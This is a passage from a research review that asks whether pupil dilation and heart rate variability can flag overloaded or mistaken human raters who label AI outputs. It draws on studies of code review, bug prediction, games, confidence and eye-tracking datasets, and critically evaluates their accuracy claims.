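When an overloaded rater keeps trying, her overload is harder to distinguish from hard but successful work, because pupil size and RMSSD are expected to be nearly the same in both cases. Measuring RMSSD as well as pupil size adds little if both respond to effort but not to whether it succeeds. Pupil size over time could still show the difference, with the rater's pupils widening as she reads and then levelling off when she can take in no more.

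Johnson and colleagues provide some support for this idea. People whose pupils peaked later in the string of digits tended to have longer memory spans on a separate test. The correlation was 0.30 after adjustment for how much people had recalled during the pupil recording. But the researchers averaged four strings per person and could match every second of the recording to a particular digit. A rater reads at her own pace and goes back and forth between answers, so nobody knows in advance when her load should rise.

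Pupil dilation can also level off or fall without overload. A rater who spots a decisive error halfway through an answer no longer has to think as hard, so her pupils may narrow just as they would if she had given up. De Langis and colleagues found that raters often skip the ends of answers they reject, which would produce the same pattern in raters who have judged the pair correctly.

Changing the reward might distinguish overload from hard work or fatigue better than recording more signals. Matuz and colleagues cite several studies in which tired people did much better once researchers offered them a reward, and one in which the recovery came with lower HRV. If a bonus makes a rater's pupils widen more and her accuracy on gold items recover, she had probably been holding back effort. If her pupils were already wide and her accuracy stays low despite the bonus, the pairs are probably too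 hard for her.

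## Do the signals predict mistakes?

Computer programs that use pupil or heart signals can predict some mistakes in programming and gaming. It is less clear that the signals contribute much to these predictions, because most of the programs also use information that is easier to collect, such as how long a person spent reading. Studies that tested the inputs separately had conflicting results, and the two most recent found little benefit from pupil size or HRV. The timing of the measurement also matters. In a 2026 experiment, pupils widened more when people were confident in an answer they had just given, which is the opposite of what we would expect if wider pupils simply meant overload.

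Code review is fairly similar to rating AI answers. A reviewer reads a program and looks for bugs before the program is used. Like a rater, she may approve something she has not fully understood. But missed bugs are easier to study than bad ratings, because researchers can check whether the program works and count the bugs she missed.

### Difficult code is not the same as missed bugs

Early studies in this field predicted difficulty, not mistakes. Fritz, Begel and colleagues (2014), in *Using Psycho-Physiological Measures to Assess Task Difficulty in Software Development*, recorded 15 professional programmers with an eye tracker, a scalp sensor for brain activity and a skin sensor that responds to sweat. Their program predicted which pieces of code a programmer would find hard. When it labelled code difficult, it was right about 65% of the time for a new programmer and 84% for a new task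 (its precision). Like the research on personal baselines, this suggests that such programs adapt to new work more easily than to new people.

In a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, *Quality Assessment of Inspection and Code Development Using Non-Intrusive Physiological Indicators*, Bernardes (2022) used HRV and pupil size to classify how complex a section of code was while people inspected it. Bernardes tested 31 heart measures over windows of ten seconds to three minutes and rated the classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found and runs from 0 to 1. The heart measures scored between 0.66 and 0.75 with windows of 30 seconds or more, and pupil fluctuations scored 0.76.

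A 30-second window would suit raters much better than the usual five minutes. However, RMSSD was not among the five measures that Bernardes found most reliable in short windows. One of the five was the average interval between beats, which is heart rate in another form. Bernardes also chose the frequencies of pupil fluctuation that correlated best with HRV, so the pupil signal may largely duplicate HRV.

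Even a perfect measure of difficulty would predict mistakes poorly. Suppose half the sections of a program are hard and half are easy, and a reviewer misses something in 30% of the hard sections and 10% of the easy ones. Flagging every hard section would catch three quarters of the sections where she missed something, but she would have missed nothing in 70% of the flagged sections. Software can also estimate the complexity of code from its text, without sensors.

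### Predicting whether a reviewer found the bugs

Hijazi, Duraes and colleagues (2023) tried to predict review failures directly in *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*. Their system takes heart signals from a device such as a smartwatch. An inexpensive desktop eye tracker measures the reviewer's pupils and shows which region of code she is looking at. The system uses these signals to estimate her load and classify how well she has reviewed each region. It then tells her whether to repeat the review and which regions to look at again.

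The system predicted the quality of reviews, measured by how well people found bugs, with 87.77% accuracy, give or take 4.65 points. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the system had ranked the reviews in exactly the right order. The result is encouraging for an overload flag because it concerns errors of judgement by people reading a text, and the researchers used both HRV and pupil dilation.

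But Hijazi and colleagues also gave the program the reviewer's expertise, the complexity of the code, the time she spent on the review and the number of times she returned to a region of the code. Any of these could predict missed bugs without any physiological data. A novice who spends ten seconds on a complicated function and never goes back to it has probably missed something, whatever her heart rate. The program reached 87.77% accuracy using all the inputs together, so we can't tell from that figure how accurate it would be without the heart and pupil data.

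*iReview* (Madeira, 2022), a presentation of a tool from the same project, lists five inputs: HRV, code complexity, reading time, experience and revisits. Only HRV comes from the body. The tool counts a region as badly reviewed if the reviewer missed any bug in it, so regions with more bugs are more likely to be counted as badly reviewed. If a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each bug independently, she will fully review a region with one bug 80% of the time but a region with three bugs only 51% of the time, even though her attention is the same in both. A program could therefore predict many bad reviews by learning which regions contain the most bugs, and complexity would be a useful clue.

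The significance of 88% accuracy also depends on how often reviewers fail. If half of the reviews were poor, the system would be much better than guessing, which would be right half the time. If nearly nine in ten were good, a program could do about as well by labeling every review good, although that would not produce a high correlation. The accuracy would also mean less if the same pieces of code appeared in training and testing, because the program could learn which pieces people tend to get wrong.

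Hijazi and colleagues also validated their load estimates against scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG). This supports using HRV and pupil dilation to measure load without EEG. But because EEG is itself a measure of load, the comparison doesn't establish whether a reviewer missed a bug or whether high load caused the miss.

Much of the related work comes from the same group in Coimbra, so it is not an independent replication. A second master's thesis, *iReview* (Cruz, 2022), developed the tool with HRV and skin conductance, again alongside complexity, review time and revisits. Its test material was three pieces of code, including one that sorts a list and one that removes duplicates from it. *A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Load Surrogates Using the Eye-Tracker* (Gao, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which Hijazi and Madeira co-wrote, returned to the earlier problem of estimating load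 while people read code. Madeira's presentation also mentions a pending patent on scoring reviews, which may give the group a financial interest in the method.

### Predicting bugs while people write code

Müller and Fritz (2016), in *Using (Bio)Metrics to Predict Code Quality Online*, studied people who make the mistakes rather than reviewers who look for them. They followed ten professional developers at work for two weeks. According to conference notes on the blog Felienne, the developers wore a chest sensor, a wristband or both, and the researchers sometimes interrupted them to ask how difficult their code was. Later code reviews found 162 quality concerns, including bugs and code that was hard to understand, in 1,109 classes and methods (the units into which programmers divide code).

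The body signals predicted these concerns more than 26% better than a naive classifier, and also outperformed traditional measures of the code, such as its complexity. One possible reason is that difficulty depends on the developer as well as the code. According to the notes on Felienne, developers found code simpler the more they had worked with it, although the measures of the code did not change. Body signals could reflect this familiarity, which a complexity score can't capture. Similarly, a pair of answers about tax law is harder to judge for a rater who has never filed a return.

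The 26% is hard to translate into bugs caught. If each concern affected a different class or method, about 85% of the classes and methods had no concern, and a classifier that always answered "no concern" would be 85% accurate. No classifier can improve on that by 26%, so the comparison must use another measure or a more balanced sample. Boing Boing's *Programmers' stress levels can accurately predict the quality of their code* (2016) quotes the researchers as saying that the signals helped to detect half of the bugs that reviewers found. That would be much less useful if false alarms were common. The article also says that stress predicted code quality better than code review did. This can't be right, because the reviews supplied the list of problems that the signals had to predict.

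Müller and Fritz repeated part of their own work with only five developers at another company in another country, and some of the findings held up.

Seven years later, Laudato, Scalabrino and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion about body signals in *Predicting Bugs by Monitoring Developers During Task Execution* (2023). They studied 20 developers, nearly all students. Each had to write two programs and repair two others, in tasks chosen to take about half an hour. An automatic test then showed whether the result worked. The developers wore a wristband that recorded heartbeats and skin conductance, and a headband that recorded brain activity. Software logged their typing and mouse use, and questionnaires asked about experience, mood and tiredness.

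The researchers trained one model on this information about the developer, another on measures of the finished code (such as its length and number of functions), and a third on both. They tested each model on a developer whose data they had left out of training, and repeated this for all 20 developers. Of the 80 pieces of code, 48 contained a bug.

| Information used | Buggy results caught (of 48) | Working results wrongly flagged (of 32) | Accuracy |
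|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 41 | 12 | 76% |
| Code | 33 | 2 | 79% |
| Both | 43 | 8 | 84% |
| None (always answer "buggy") | 48 | 32 | 60% |

The combined model caught ten more bugs than the code model but raised six more false alarms, so it was right about four more results overall. This trade is probably good if a false alarm leads to a second look at a short program, but the case for it is weaker if sound work is discarded.

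The developer information included more than body signals. When Laudato and colleagues tested each source alone, typing and mouse activity reached 78%, slightly more than all the developer information together. The wristband and the questionnaires each reached 66%, and the headband 64%. The four extra correct predictions in the combined model may therefore have come from typing and mouse activity, and the study gives little reason to attribute them to the heartbeat.

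Even the wristband's small advantage over guessing is doubtful. An accuracy of 66% means about 53 of the 80 results were correct, while always answering "buggy" would have got 48 right. The researchers tried 352 combinations of settings for each model and kept the most accurate, which could easily have gained five correct results by luck. The selection procedure did choose heart measures in every round of the developer model, and variation in heart rate during the last minute in every round of the combined model. But this doesn't show that either model would have been worse without them.

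On the other hand, the experiment may overstate how well measures of code and typing predict mistakes. Everyone worked on the same four problems, so the length and structure of the code may have revealed which problem it was. The amount of typing could have distinguished programs written from scratch from programs that only needed fixing. A model could then do well by learning which of the four problems most people failed. This would not help with preference labels, where a rater usually sees a pair of answers for the first time and the system may have no record of how others judged that pair.

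The developer for whom the model did worst had unusually high skin conductance, which a simplified version of the model treated as a sign of buggy code even when the code worked. The researchers suspect stress from some other source, and the developer's questionnaires showed a somewhat more negative mood than most. A rater who arrives at work upset could trigger the same false alarms all day, and a baseline recorded on a calmer day would not prevent them.

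A study by Züger and colleagues, which Laudato and colleagues describe, found a similar pattern when predicting whether developers could be interrupted. For two weeks, 13 professional developers supplied data on their computer use, heart activity, sleep and movement. Predictions were 74.8% accurate using computer data, 68.3% using body data, and 75.7% using both. The body data was informative, but most of its information overlapped with the computer data.

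These accuracies are mostly of historical interest because the data sets were small and newer methods might extract more from the same signals. The comparisons between inputs are more useful but conflict. Body signals predicted better than measures of code for Müller and Fritz, and worse for Laudato and colleagues. Müller and Fritz predicted reviewers' concerns about real work over two weeks, while Laudato and colleagues predicted whether short exercises passed a test. Neither task is clearly closer to preference labelling. The best-supported part of this older research is the prediction of developers' emotions and sense of progress, where Girardi and colleagues confirmed and extended earlier findings by Müller and Fritz. Programming has also changed, and *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) sets out to compare eye tracking and HRV with scored performance when developers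 work with AI.

### Predicting failure in advance

The signals would be more useful if they warned of a mistake before it happened. In *Signals of Success and Struggle*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether eye and heart signals during easy work could predict failure in harder work. They recruited 35 people who had never played *Slay the Spire*, a game in which players choose cards to attack enemies or defend themselves. The players spent up to 25 minutes on easier fights and then faced a much harder final opponent. Nineteen players beat this opponent and 16 lost.

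The researchers used only the signals from the easier fights to predict who would win. As in the study by Laudato and colleagues, they always tested the model on a player whose data it had not been trained on. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for winners and losers, so guessing scores 0.50. The model scored 0.83 with eye data, 0.70 with heart data, and 0.86 with both. With both, it classified 30 of the 35 players correctly, only one more than with eye data alone.

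When Cao and colleagues removed pupil size from the eye model, its accuracy stayed at 0.83. Accuracy fell to 0.69 without information about rapid eye movements, and to 0.40 without information about which parts of the screen people looked at. Winners spent more time looking at their potions, single-use items that can rescue a player in a hard fight. The model seems to have identified people who had worked out what mattered in the game, which is closer to skill than to overload.

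HRV did little better than pupil size. Average heart rate and its range were the most useful heart measures, ahead of HRV. The conditions were unfavourable to both signals. The researchers acknowledge that the game's changing brightness would have affected the pupils, and they calculated HRV from windows of only 15 seconds. Plain text on a steady background would distort pupil measurements less.

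The overall accuracy may also be too high. The researchers narrowed 35 measures to 12, partly with tests that compared winners and losers. If those tests included the players on whom they later tested the model, they chose the measures partly for how well they separated winners from losers among those same players. A simpler type of classifier scored 0.50 with the combined data, no better than guessing, so the result depends heavily on the choice of classifier.

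There was also only one outcome per player. A model that predicts who will lose doesn't show when a player made a bad move, and a loss can follow from one mistake or dozens. The equivalent for raters would be predicting who will do badly on a batch of difficult pairs, which a company can already do from each rater's results on gold items. Gaze data could still be useful for checking individual labels, for example by showing that a rater never read the paragraph that contains the error.

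### Confidence and mistakes that people notice

When people program or play games, nobody knows exactly when they make up their minds. Laboratory experiments can separate the moments before and after a decision. Lenzoni, Horngacher and colleagues, in *Pupil dilation as a physiological marker of metacognitive processes* (2026), used such an experiment to study how the pupil responds when people evaluate their own answers.

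Sixty young adults looked at drawings of figures made of cubes. In one task they picked the figure that was a rotated copy of another, in a second the one with the same number of cubes, and in a third the one they had memorized earlier. Two seconds after each drawing disappeared, a scale appeared for them to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. They were right more often when they felt more confident, so the ratings were a reasonable guide to accuracy.

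In all three tasks run by Lenzoni and colleagues, pupils widened most when people gave their highest confidence ratings, less at the next level, and least at the two lowest levels, which did not differ from each other. The researchers had expected the opposite. In an earlier listening experiment by Lempert and colleagues, pupils had widened more when people were less confident. But Lempert's team measured the pupil before people answered, and Lenzoni's team measured it during the confidence rating. A wide pupil may reflect doubt or effort while someone is still deciding, and something else, perhaps closer attention, after the decision.

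The pupil scores call for caution because the researchers rescaled the recording from each trial by its own variability. A high score means that the pupil widened a lot compared with its other movements on that trial, but not necessarily by more millimetres than on other trials. Confident trials might score higher simply because the pupil was steadier.

If the finding carries over to preference labels, a wide pupil just before the click might come from a rater who is struggling, and a wide pupil just after it from one who is sure of her choice. A system that averaged pupil size over the second or two around the click could therefore discard some of the most reliable labels. Measuring only before the click would not solve the problem, because the re-reading in PreferRead suggests that raters often decide earlier.

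The same team also studied how pupils respond to mistakes. Forty-eight people saw colour names and had to press a button when the word matched its ink colour, but hold back when it didn't or when the same matching word appeared twice in a row. After each word they reported whether they had made an error. They were right on 90% of trials and noticed about three quarters of their errors. The table shows average pupil dilation after the response, on the same rescaled measure.

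| Response | Average dilation |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.12 |
| Error that the person missed | 0.88 |
| Error that the person noticed | 1.36 |

The larger dilation after noticed errors agrees with earlier work by Wessel and colleagues on eye movements. It is also plausible, because realizing that one has pressed the wrong button is surprising and a little unpleasant, and both surprise and emotion widen the pupil.

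For a company checking labels, the errors that raters don't notice matter more than the ones they do. A rater who realizes she clicked the wrong answer can correct it herself if the software has an undo button, which costs far less than an eye tracker. A rater who chooses a persuasive but false answer usually believes she chose well. In that case her pupils would not react to the mistake, though confidence might widen them.

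The averages suggest that pupils responded even to missed errors, because they dilated much more after them than after correct responses. The same effect in preference labeling would be very useful, but the evidence is weak. One passage in the paper's results reports less dilation after missed errors than after correct responses, which contradicts both the averages and the paper's discussion. Each person's average for missed errors also rests on few cases. A typical participant made errors on 10% of 368 trials and missed a quarter of those errors, or about nine.

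The task could also explain the difference. People were supposed to hold back from pressing the button on only about a quarter of the trials, and pressing it on one of these was an error. Most correct responses came on the common trials, where the word matched the ink color. A rare or conflicting word might widen the pupil even if a person never suspects a mistake. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare right and wrong responses to equally rare and confusing items.

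The heart also slows after people become aware of a mistake, according to research cited by Lenzoni and colleagues. A brief slowdown makes the intervals between beats less even, so it could raise RMSSD when heavy load would otherwise lower it. One slowdown would probably have little effect on RMSSD measured over several minutes, which include hundreds of beats, but a series of mistakes might have more.

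In the colour task, people whose pupils widened more after errors they noticed were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.59). They also responded more slowly, which suggests that they were more careful. A company that flagged raters whose pupils widened a lot after a click might therefore single out its most careful workers.

Dilation can also depend on which answer a person gives. Lenzoni and colleagues describe an experiment by de Gee, Knapen and Donner in which people tried to detect a faint image. Their pupil dilation reflected what they were about to decide and whether they generally favoured one answer. If raters' pupils likewise widened more when they went against a habit, such as preferring the longer answer, filtering out labels with large dilations would keep more of the habitual choices and strengthen that bias in the training data.

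## What has been recorded from people judging AI outputs?

At least five recent studies recorded eye movements from people who were judging AI outputs or believed they were. Only one used pupil size to predict people's judgements, and pupil size seems to have added little. None of the five datasets includes heart data. Most of the researchers were trying to predict which output a person prefers, not which labels are wrong.

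### Five sets of recordings

Three of the studies used text. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports eye tracking from 38 students for a dataset called GREAT. Each student read 15 pairs of short answers from language models, one answer after the other, and marked a preference for each pair on a five-point scale. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure with 24 people and 360 prompts, and also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating. These participants could skip some prompts if they felt unqualified to judge the answers.

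*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes IFLLM, a dataset of 1,336 conversations between 59 crowdworkers and language models, recorded outside the laboratory. The workers chose the topics. In some conversations they scored one answer at a time, and in others they compared two answers side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

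The other two studies used pictures. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each completed 60 trials. In each trial, they saw a text prompt with two AI-generated images, chose the image they preferred and said how confident they were. In *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?* (Mohamed Selim, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), 30 people agreed or disagreed with captions for 154 photographs. The researchers told them that a machine-learning model had written the captions, but the captions came from an existing dataset. Half contained one wrong word, such as "orange" for a banana.

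| Study | Recorded | Predicted or compared | Pupil size |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Eye movements | Earlier raters' preferences and the readers' own | Not analysed |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Eye movements, pupil size, skin conductance | Reading of answers that earlier raters had chosen or rejected | Described but not tested |
| Chang and colleagues | Webcam gaze, mouse | The workers' own preferences | Not analysed |
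| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Eye movements | People's own preferences and confidence | Not analysed |
| Mohamed Selim and colleagues | Eye movements, pupil size, video of the face | Whether people agreed with a caption | Used in some models |

### Predicting a preference is not finding a mistake

A program can predict raters' preferences very well without detecting bad labels. For example, if a rater stops reading after the left-hand answer and chooses it every time, a program that uses her gaze data will predict her choices perfectly, even though her labels are no better than chance.

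Chang and colleagues sorted eye movements into typical patterns and found one group of readers who barely read the answers. The researchers had already removed 24 of their original 83 workers after checking how much they looked at the answers and how well they summarized their conversations, so the dataset has probably lost some of its most disengaged raters.

In the side-by-side comparisons, a standard reward model given only the text predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A program that used gaze and mouse features, such as how far into each answer the worker had read, reached 64%. Text alone predicted preferences poorly, partly because the answers came from capable models and rarely contained obvious errors. The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons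 on which they then tested the program.

Accuracy fell further when Chang and colleagues removed the mouse features than when they removed the webcam's gaze features. The difference depended on the length of the answer. People have to move the mouse into a long answer to scroll through it, and the mouse then follows their reading. With short answers they can leave it anywhere, and the program relied more on gaze. The mouse result is useful to companies because websites can record mouse movements without a camera.

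He and colleagues used students' eye movements to predict labels that other people, whose eyes were not tracked, had already given the same texts in MT-Bench, a public dataset. Three eye measures together explained about 10% of the variation in those labels. The predictability of the wording, as measured by a language model, explained 6%, and all four measures together explained only 12%.

Second, He and colleagues predicted the students' own preferences. They trained a small reward model on a condensed representation of each text, its predictability and the eye measures, using a Bradley-Terry formula like the one for ordinary preference labels. On the roughly 30% of the data where students had a strong preference, the best combination of eye measures raised accuracy from 60.1% to 63.9%. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

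The eye measures are also hard to interpret. Texts with better labels had longer viewing times per pixel but shorter total viewing times. The researchers had predicted faster reading per pixel for better texts. They found the opposite but described the result as support for their hypothesis.

Other studies disagree about whether people look longer at what they like. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent slightly longer per word reading answers that earlier raters had rejected. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people looked longer at the image they chose, for an average of 2.30 seconds against 2.13 for the other. The results may differ because participants in the image study could see both images at once and go back to their favourite, while the text studies showed the answers one at a time. Since people may look longer at either the output they prefer or the one they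 reject, a program trained on one layout might fail with another.

Cleaning the data may also have removed signs of overload. He and colleagues discarded 83 of 570 pairs because the reading time was far from average, the eye tracker had lost track of the student's eyes too often, or the student had not given a rating in time. An overloaded student might well read unusually slowly or miss the rating deadline.

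### Reward models that use gaze

Much of this research aims to improve reward models by giving them information about how people read. Most developers have no eye-tracking data, so some researchers use synthetic gaze instead. They train a program on recordings of people reading, and it then predicts from the text alone how long a reader would look at each word. The reward model receives these predictions along with the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe two such projects. Some of the researchers who made the OASST-ETC dataset worked on one of them and reported that gaze features made reward models more accurate.

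Synthetic gaze cannot help to detect overload, because the program that generates it uses only the text and so makes the same prediction for a fresh rater and an exhausted one. It may give a reward model information about which words usually take effort to read, but not about the person who gave a particular label.

Synthetic gaze is also an imperfect substitute for real gaze. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared the two on the same answers. Real readers stopped on words more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones, but the synthetic data showed no significant difference. For total reading time per word, the effect was 0.20 standard deviations with real gaze and 0.12 with synthetic gaze. They attributed these differences partly to the training data of the program that generated the synthetic gaze, which did not include people choosing between answers.

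Chang and colleagues used a program to predict from workers' behaviour which answers the workers would prefer. They then trained eight language models on these predictions with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour preferred answers without a separate reward model. Answer quality rose by 0.35 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.12 when a text-based reward model supplied the preferences.

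This is fairly good evidence that behaviour contains useful information about preferences. But the program learned from the workers' own labels, so it would also have learned any mistakes they made consistently.

### Uncertain choices

Confidence is more closely related to label noise than preference is, because a person who is unsure may be guessing. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence as low, medium or high after every choice. They trained programs to separate high-confidence choices from the rest using eye movements, and tested each program on people whose data it had not been trained on. They analyzed 1,740 choices by 29 people, excluding one person who reported high confidence on 59 of 60 trials.

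| Information used | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of switches between the images | 66.1% | 0.70 |
| All gaze features | 62.4% | 0.67 |
| Time taken to choose | 58.1% | 0.66 |
| None (always answer "not highly confident") | 55.0% | 0.50 |

The ranking score is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen uncertain trial as more uncertain than a randomly chosen confident one. By this measure, counting switches was only slightly better than timing the choice, which needs no eye tracker. The gap in accuracy is wider, perhaps because people work at different speeds, so a cut-off time that suits some does not suit a new person.

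How often people switched between the images provides some information beyond how long they took. They switched 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low, 0.34 times when it was medium and 0.31 times when it was high. The difference is statistically clear across all the trials, but over an average trial of 11 seconds it amounts to less than one extra switch.

Participants each gave about 28 high, 22 medium and 10 low confidence ratings, so more than two thirds of the "uncertain" trials had medium ratings. The program might detect low confidence alone more easily, but the researchers did not report a separate test of it.

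Even a rater with low confidence may be right. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed pairs with severe defects so that people would have to judge subtle differences in quality, so many of the remaining pairs were probably close calls. Close calls may also explain why raters in PreferRead who disagreed went back and forth between the answers more often.

The researchers suggest giving uncertain labels less weight, removing them or sending them for a second review. A second review seems safest because it can distinguish a close call from a careless choice. Asking raters how confident they are would be cheaper than tracking their eyes, but they may not always answer, or answer accurately.

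At least ten people judged each pair of images, so the data could support a more direct test. Researchers could take the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and check whether the few people who chose the other image had switched more often than usual. This would remove most of the close calls, though it would not prove that the dissenters were wrong, because tastes in images differ.

Gaze might also reveal when a person selects the wrong image by accident, if they look at one image and then select the other. During the last second before choosing, people increasingly looked at the image they were about to choose, and at the moment of choosing they were looking at it about 80% of the time. This shift was much the same at every level of confidence. A program that used only the last place a person looked predicted the choice correctly 76% of the time. But a check for accidental selections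 based on this program would flag the other 24% of choices, and people surely press the wrong key far less often than that.

### What pupil size contributed

Mohamed Selim and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on whether pupil size helps predict people's judgments of captions. Participants took just under five seconds per caption while an eye tracker recorded their eyes 250 times a second. The researchers used eye movements and pupil measures to predict whether each person had agreed or disagreed with the caption, and reported balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%.

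Programs tested on new people reached 57.0% accuracy. Programs trained separately on each person's own judgements reached 68.4%, but this figure is considerably inflated because the researchers tried nine combinations of measures and time windows for each person, then kept the most accurate one. With the same combination for everyone, accuracy was between 61.6% and 63.1%.

Luck could account for much of the difference. Each person supplied about 136 usable judgements, so an accuracy of 62% is uncertain by about four percentage points. If all nine combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, choosing the best for each person would raise the average from 62% to about 68%. Every combination used the same judgements, so the errors were not independent, and luck alone would probably produce a smaller rise. The researchers found a highly significant difference between each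 person's best and second-best combinations, but the best score can never be lower than the second best, so the test was almost certain to find one.

The researchers made three lists of measures that differed between agreement and disagreement, and comparing the lists gives a rough idea of what pupil size added. One list contains measures that differed across the whole dataset, and it includes no pupil measures. The other two contain measures that differed for at least one person in each half of the participants, and both include how much the pupil varied during a trial.

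| List of measures | Pupil measures included | Average accuracy over the three time windows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | No | 61.8% |
| First half of participants | Yes | 61.8% |
| Second half of participants | Yes | 62.5% |

The choice of list made no significant difference (p = 0.52). The lists also differ in their eye-movement measures, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pupil size, but a large contribution from pupil size seems unlikely. Average pupil size, the measure most often linked to mental effort, was not on any of the lists. Only 7 of the 30 people had any measure that differed reliably between agreement and disagreement.

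Mohamed Selim and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that pupil measures help with some people and not with others. They also point out that pupil measures were only weakly correlated with eye movements, and so contain information that eye movements don't. Both points may be true, but the extra information is useful only if it relates to the judgement, and choosing different measures for each person makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a real pattern in that person.

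The weak result is not strong evidence against using pupil size to detect overload, because the conditions were poor for measuring effort. The room lighting stayed constant, but the photographs presumably varied in brightness, which also affects pupil size. The study used pupil diameter and its variation without subtracting a baseline measured before each caption. People may also think just as hard before accepting a caption as before rejecting it.

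Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had better material for this purpose, because their participants read text. They recorded pupil size each time the eyes paused on a word, but reported only averages for each group of three readers. These ranged from 12.1 to 18.4 camera pixels, a difference of about 50%, which is much more than mental arithmetic produces. Most of it must come from differences between people or in their distance from the camera, so the averages don't measure effort.

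A better analysis of the same recordings may be possible. Participants looked at a cross on the screen before each answer, which would be a good time to measure a baseline, at least for the first answer in each pair.

Skin conductance was nearly the same for chosen and rejected answers, averaging 3.06 and 3.05 microsiemens respectively, with a standard deviation of about 2 in each case. But this comparison could hardly have detected overload, because a rater overloaded by a difficult pair is likely to be under strain while reading both answers. Subtracting one measurement from the other would largely cancel out that strain.

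*A Multimodal Investigation of Controllability and Cognitive Load in Interactive Machine Learning* directly addresses mental load in people who guide a model as it learns. The Rochester Institute of Technology's announcement of the paper, *Bone, Parth, and Alm publish paper on Cognitive Load* (2026), gives no results, so it adds no evidence about pupil size or heart rate variability.

### Mistakes already in the data

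The caption study comes closest to recording label noise, because each caption has a known answer. Accepting "orange" as a description of a banana is a mistake rather than a difference in taste. Participants judged 88.6% of the captions correctly on average, so the 4,092 usable judgements include roughly 470 mistakes, each with a recording of the person's eyes and pupils.

Mohamed Selim and colleagues wanted to know what people believed, so they trained their programs on people's own answers, whether right or wrong, and did not try to predict these mistakes. Someone who correctly accepted a good caption and someone who missed a wrong word both counted as agreeing. Even a program that detected agreement perfectly would treat these two cases alike, although a company checking labels would most want to tell them apart.

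The researchers have published their processed data, so others could check whether pupils behaved differently when people missed a wrong word than when they correctly accepted a caption for the same photograph. Two groups saw each photograph, one with the right caption and the other with the wrong one, which would help to control for brightness.

The mistakes provide less data for this purpose than their total suggests. The 30 participants made about 16 each on average, but one was right only 45.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and probably made around 70. A program could appear to detect mistakes just by recognizing that person's eyes. Researchers would have to compare each person's mistakes with the same person's correct answers, or test the program only on people whose data was not used to train it.

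The text datasets also contain possible mistakes, but these are harder to identify. In Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' study, readers chose the same answer as the original raters only 58% of the time, even though the researchers had picked answers that the original raters placed far apart. In He and colleagues' study, the students' preferences matched the earlier labels 80% of the time. Some of the mismatches must be lapses by the readers, and others will be lapses by the earlier raters or differences in taste.

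Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers spent longer on rejected answers, but the study sorted answers into chosen and rejected by the original labels. Readers agreed with those labels in 58% of trials, so in the other 42% they preferred the "rejected" answer. The longer reading times might mean that weaker answers take more work to read, but they do not show how readers treat the answers they themselves reject.

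These mismatches could still be useful for a first test of pupil size. All three members of a group judged the same answers for at least 107 of the pairs, so researchers could compare people who read the same text. If a reader disagreed with both of the others and with the original label while her pupils were unusually wide or narrow for her, a lapse would be a more plausible explanation than if only one other person had disagreed with her. With so few pairs and only three readers for each, the test could detect only a strong effect.

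## Do the signals hold up on long texts with subtle flaws?

Long texts and subtle flaws cause different problems. On a long text, changes in light, gaze and resting pupil size can obscure the pupil's response to a difficult passage. Length is less of a problem for HRV, because a five-minute recording is more likely to cover a single item when the text is long. A rater may never notice a subtle flaw, in which case it causes no extra effort or surprise that either signal could show. The evidence on both problems comes mostly from studies of reading, fact-checking and programming.

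### Reading down a long page

Pupil size can vary a good deal even when the lighting stays the same. *The impact of the pupil size artifact on pupil-based eye-tracking data* (Culemann, Heine and Hooge, 2025) reports a study of how changes in pupil size distort eye-tracking data. In it, 33 people read chapters of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in German, at about 250 words a page, with their heads on a support and the background brightness constant within each chapter. The paper also cites earlier work in which pupil size fluctuated by as much as 2 mm even in carefully controlled lighting. That figure is an extreme, but it is about 14 times the 0.14 mm difference in pupil size between the easiest and hardest arithmetic problems in de Winter and colleagues' experiment.

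Reading itself can change pupil size. Culemann and colleagues cite research linking pupil size to unexpected words and mind wandering. *Applicability and usefulness of pupillometry in the study of lexical access*, a review, also describes an experiment in which pupils widened less for words associated with brightness and more for words associated with darkness. An answer about caving might therefore produce slightly larger pupils than one about beach holidays, even if both are equally hard to judge.

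A baseline also becomes less useful as an item gets longer. At 0.32 seconds per word, roughly the pace in PreferRead, two reports of 2,000 words each take more than 21 minutes to read. Comparing the last page with a baseline from 20 minutes earlier would mix effort with slow changes in alertness. Researchers could take a new baseline on every page. Culemann and colleagues blurred each page for 0.8 seconds while readers looked at a cross, which leaves enough time for one. But if a rater is already overloaded on page three, the baseline for page four will be too high to reveal the overload.

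Scrolling changes the light that reaches the eye, so a dark block of code moving up a white page can change pupil size as much as a hard problem does. GREAT avoided this by using texts that fitted on one screen. Companies can't do that with a long report, but they could split it into pages with the same background and density of text. Raters would then find it harder to go back and check something.

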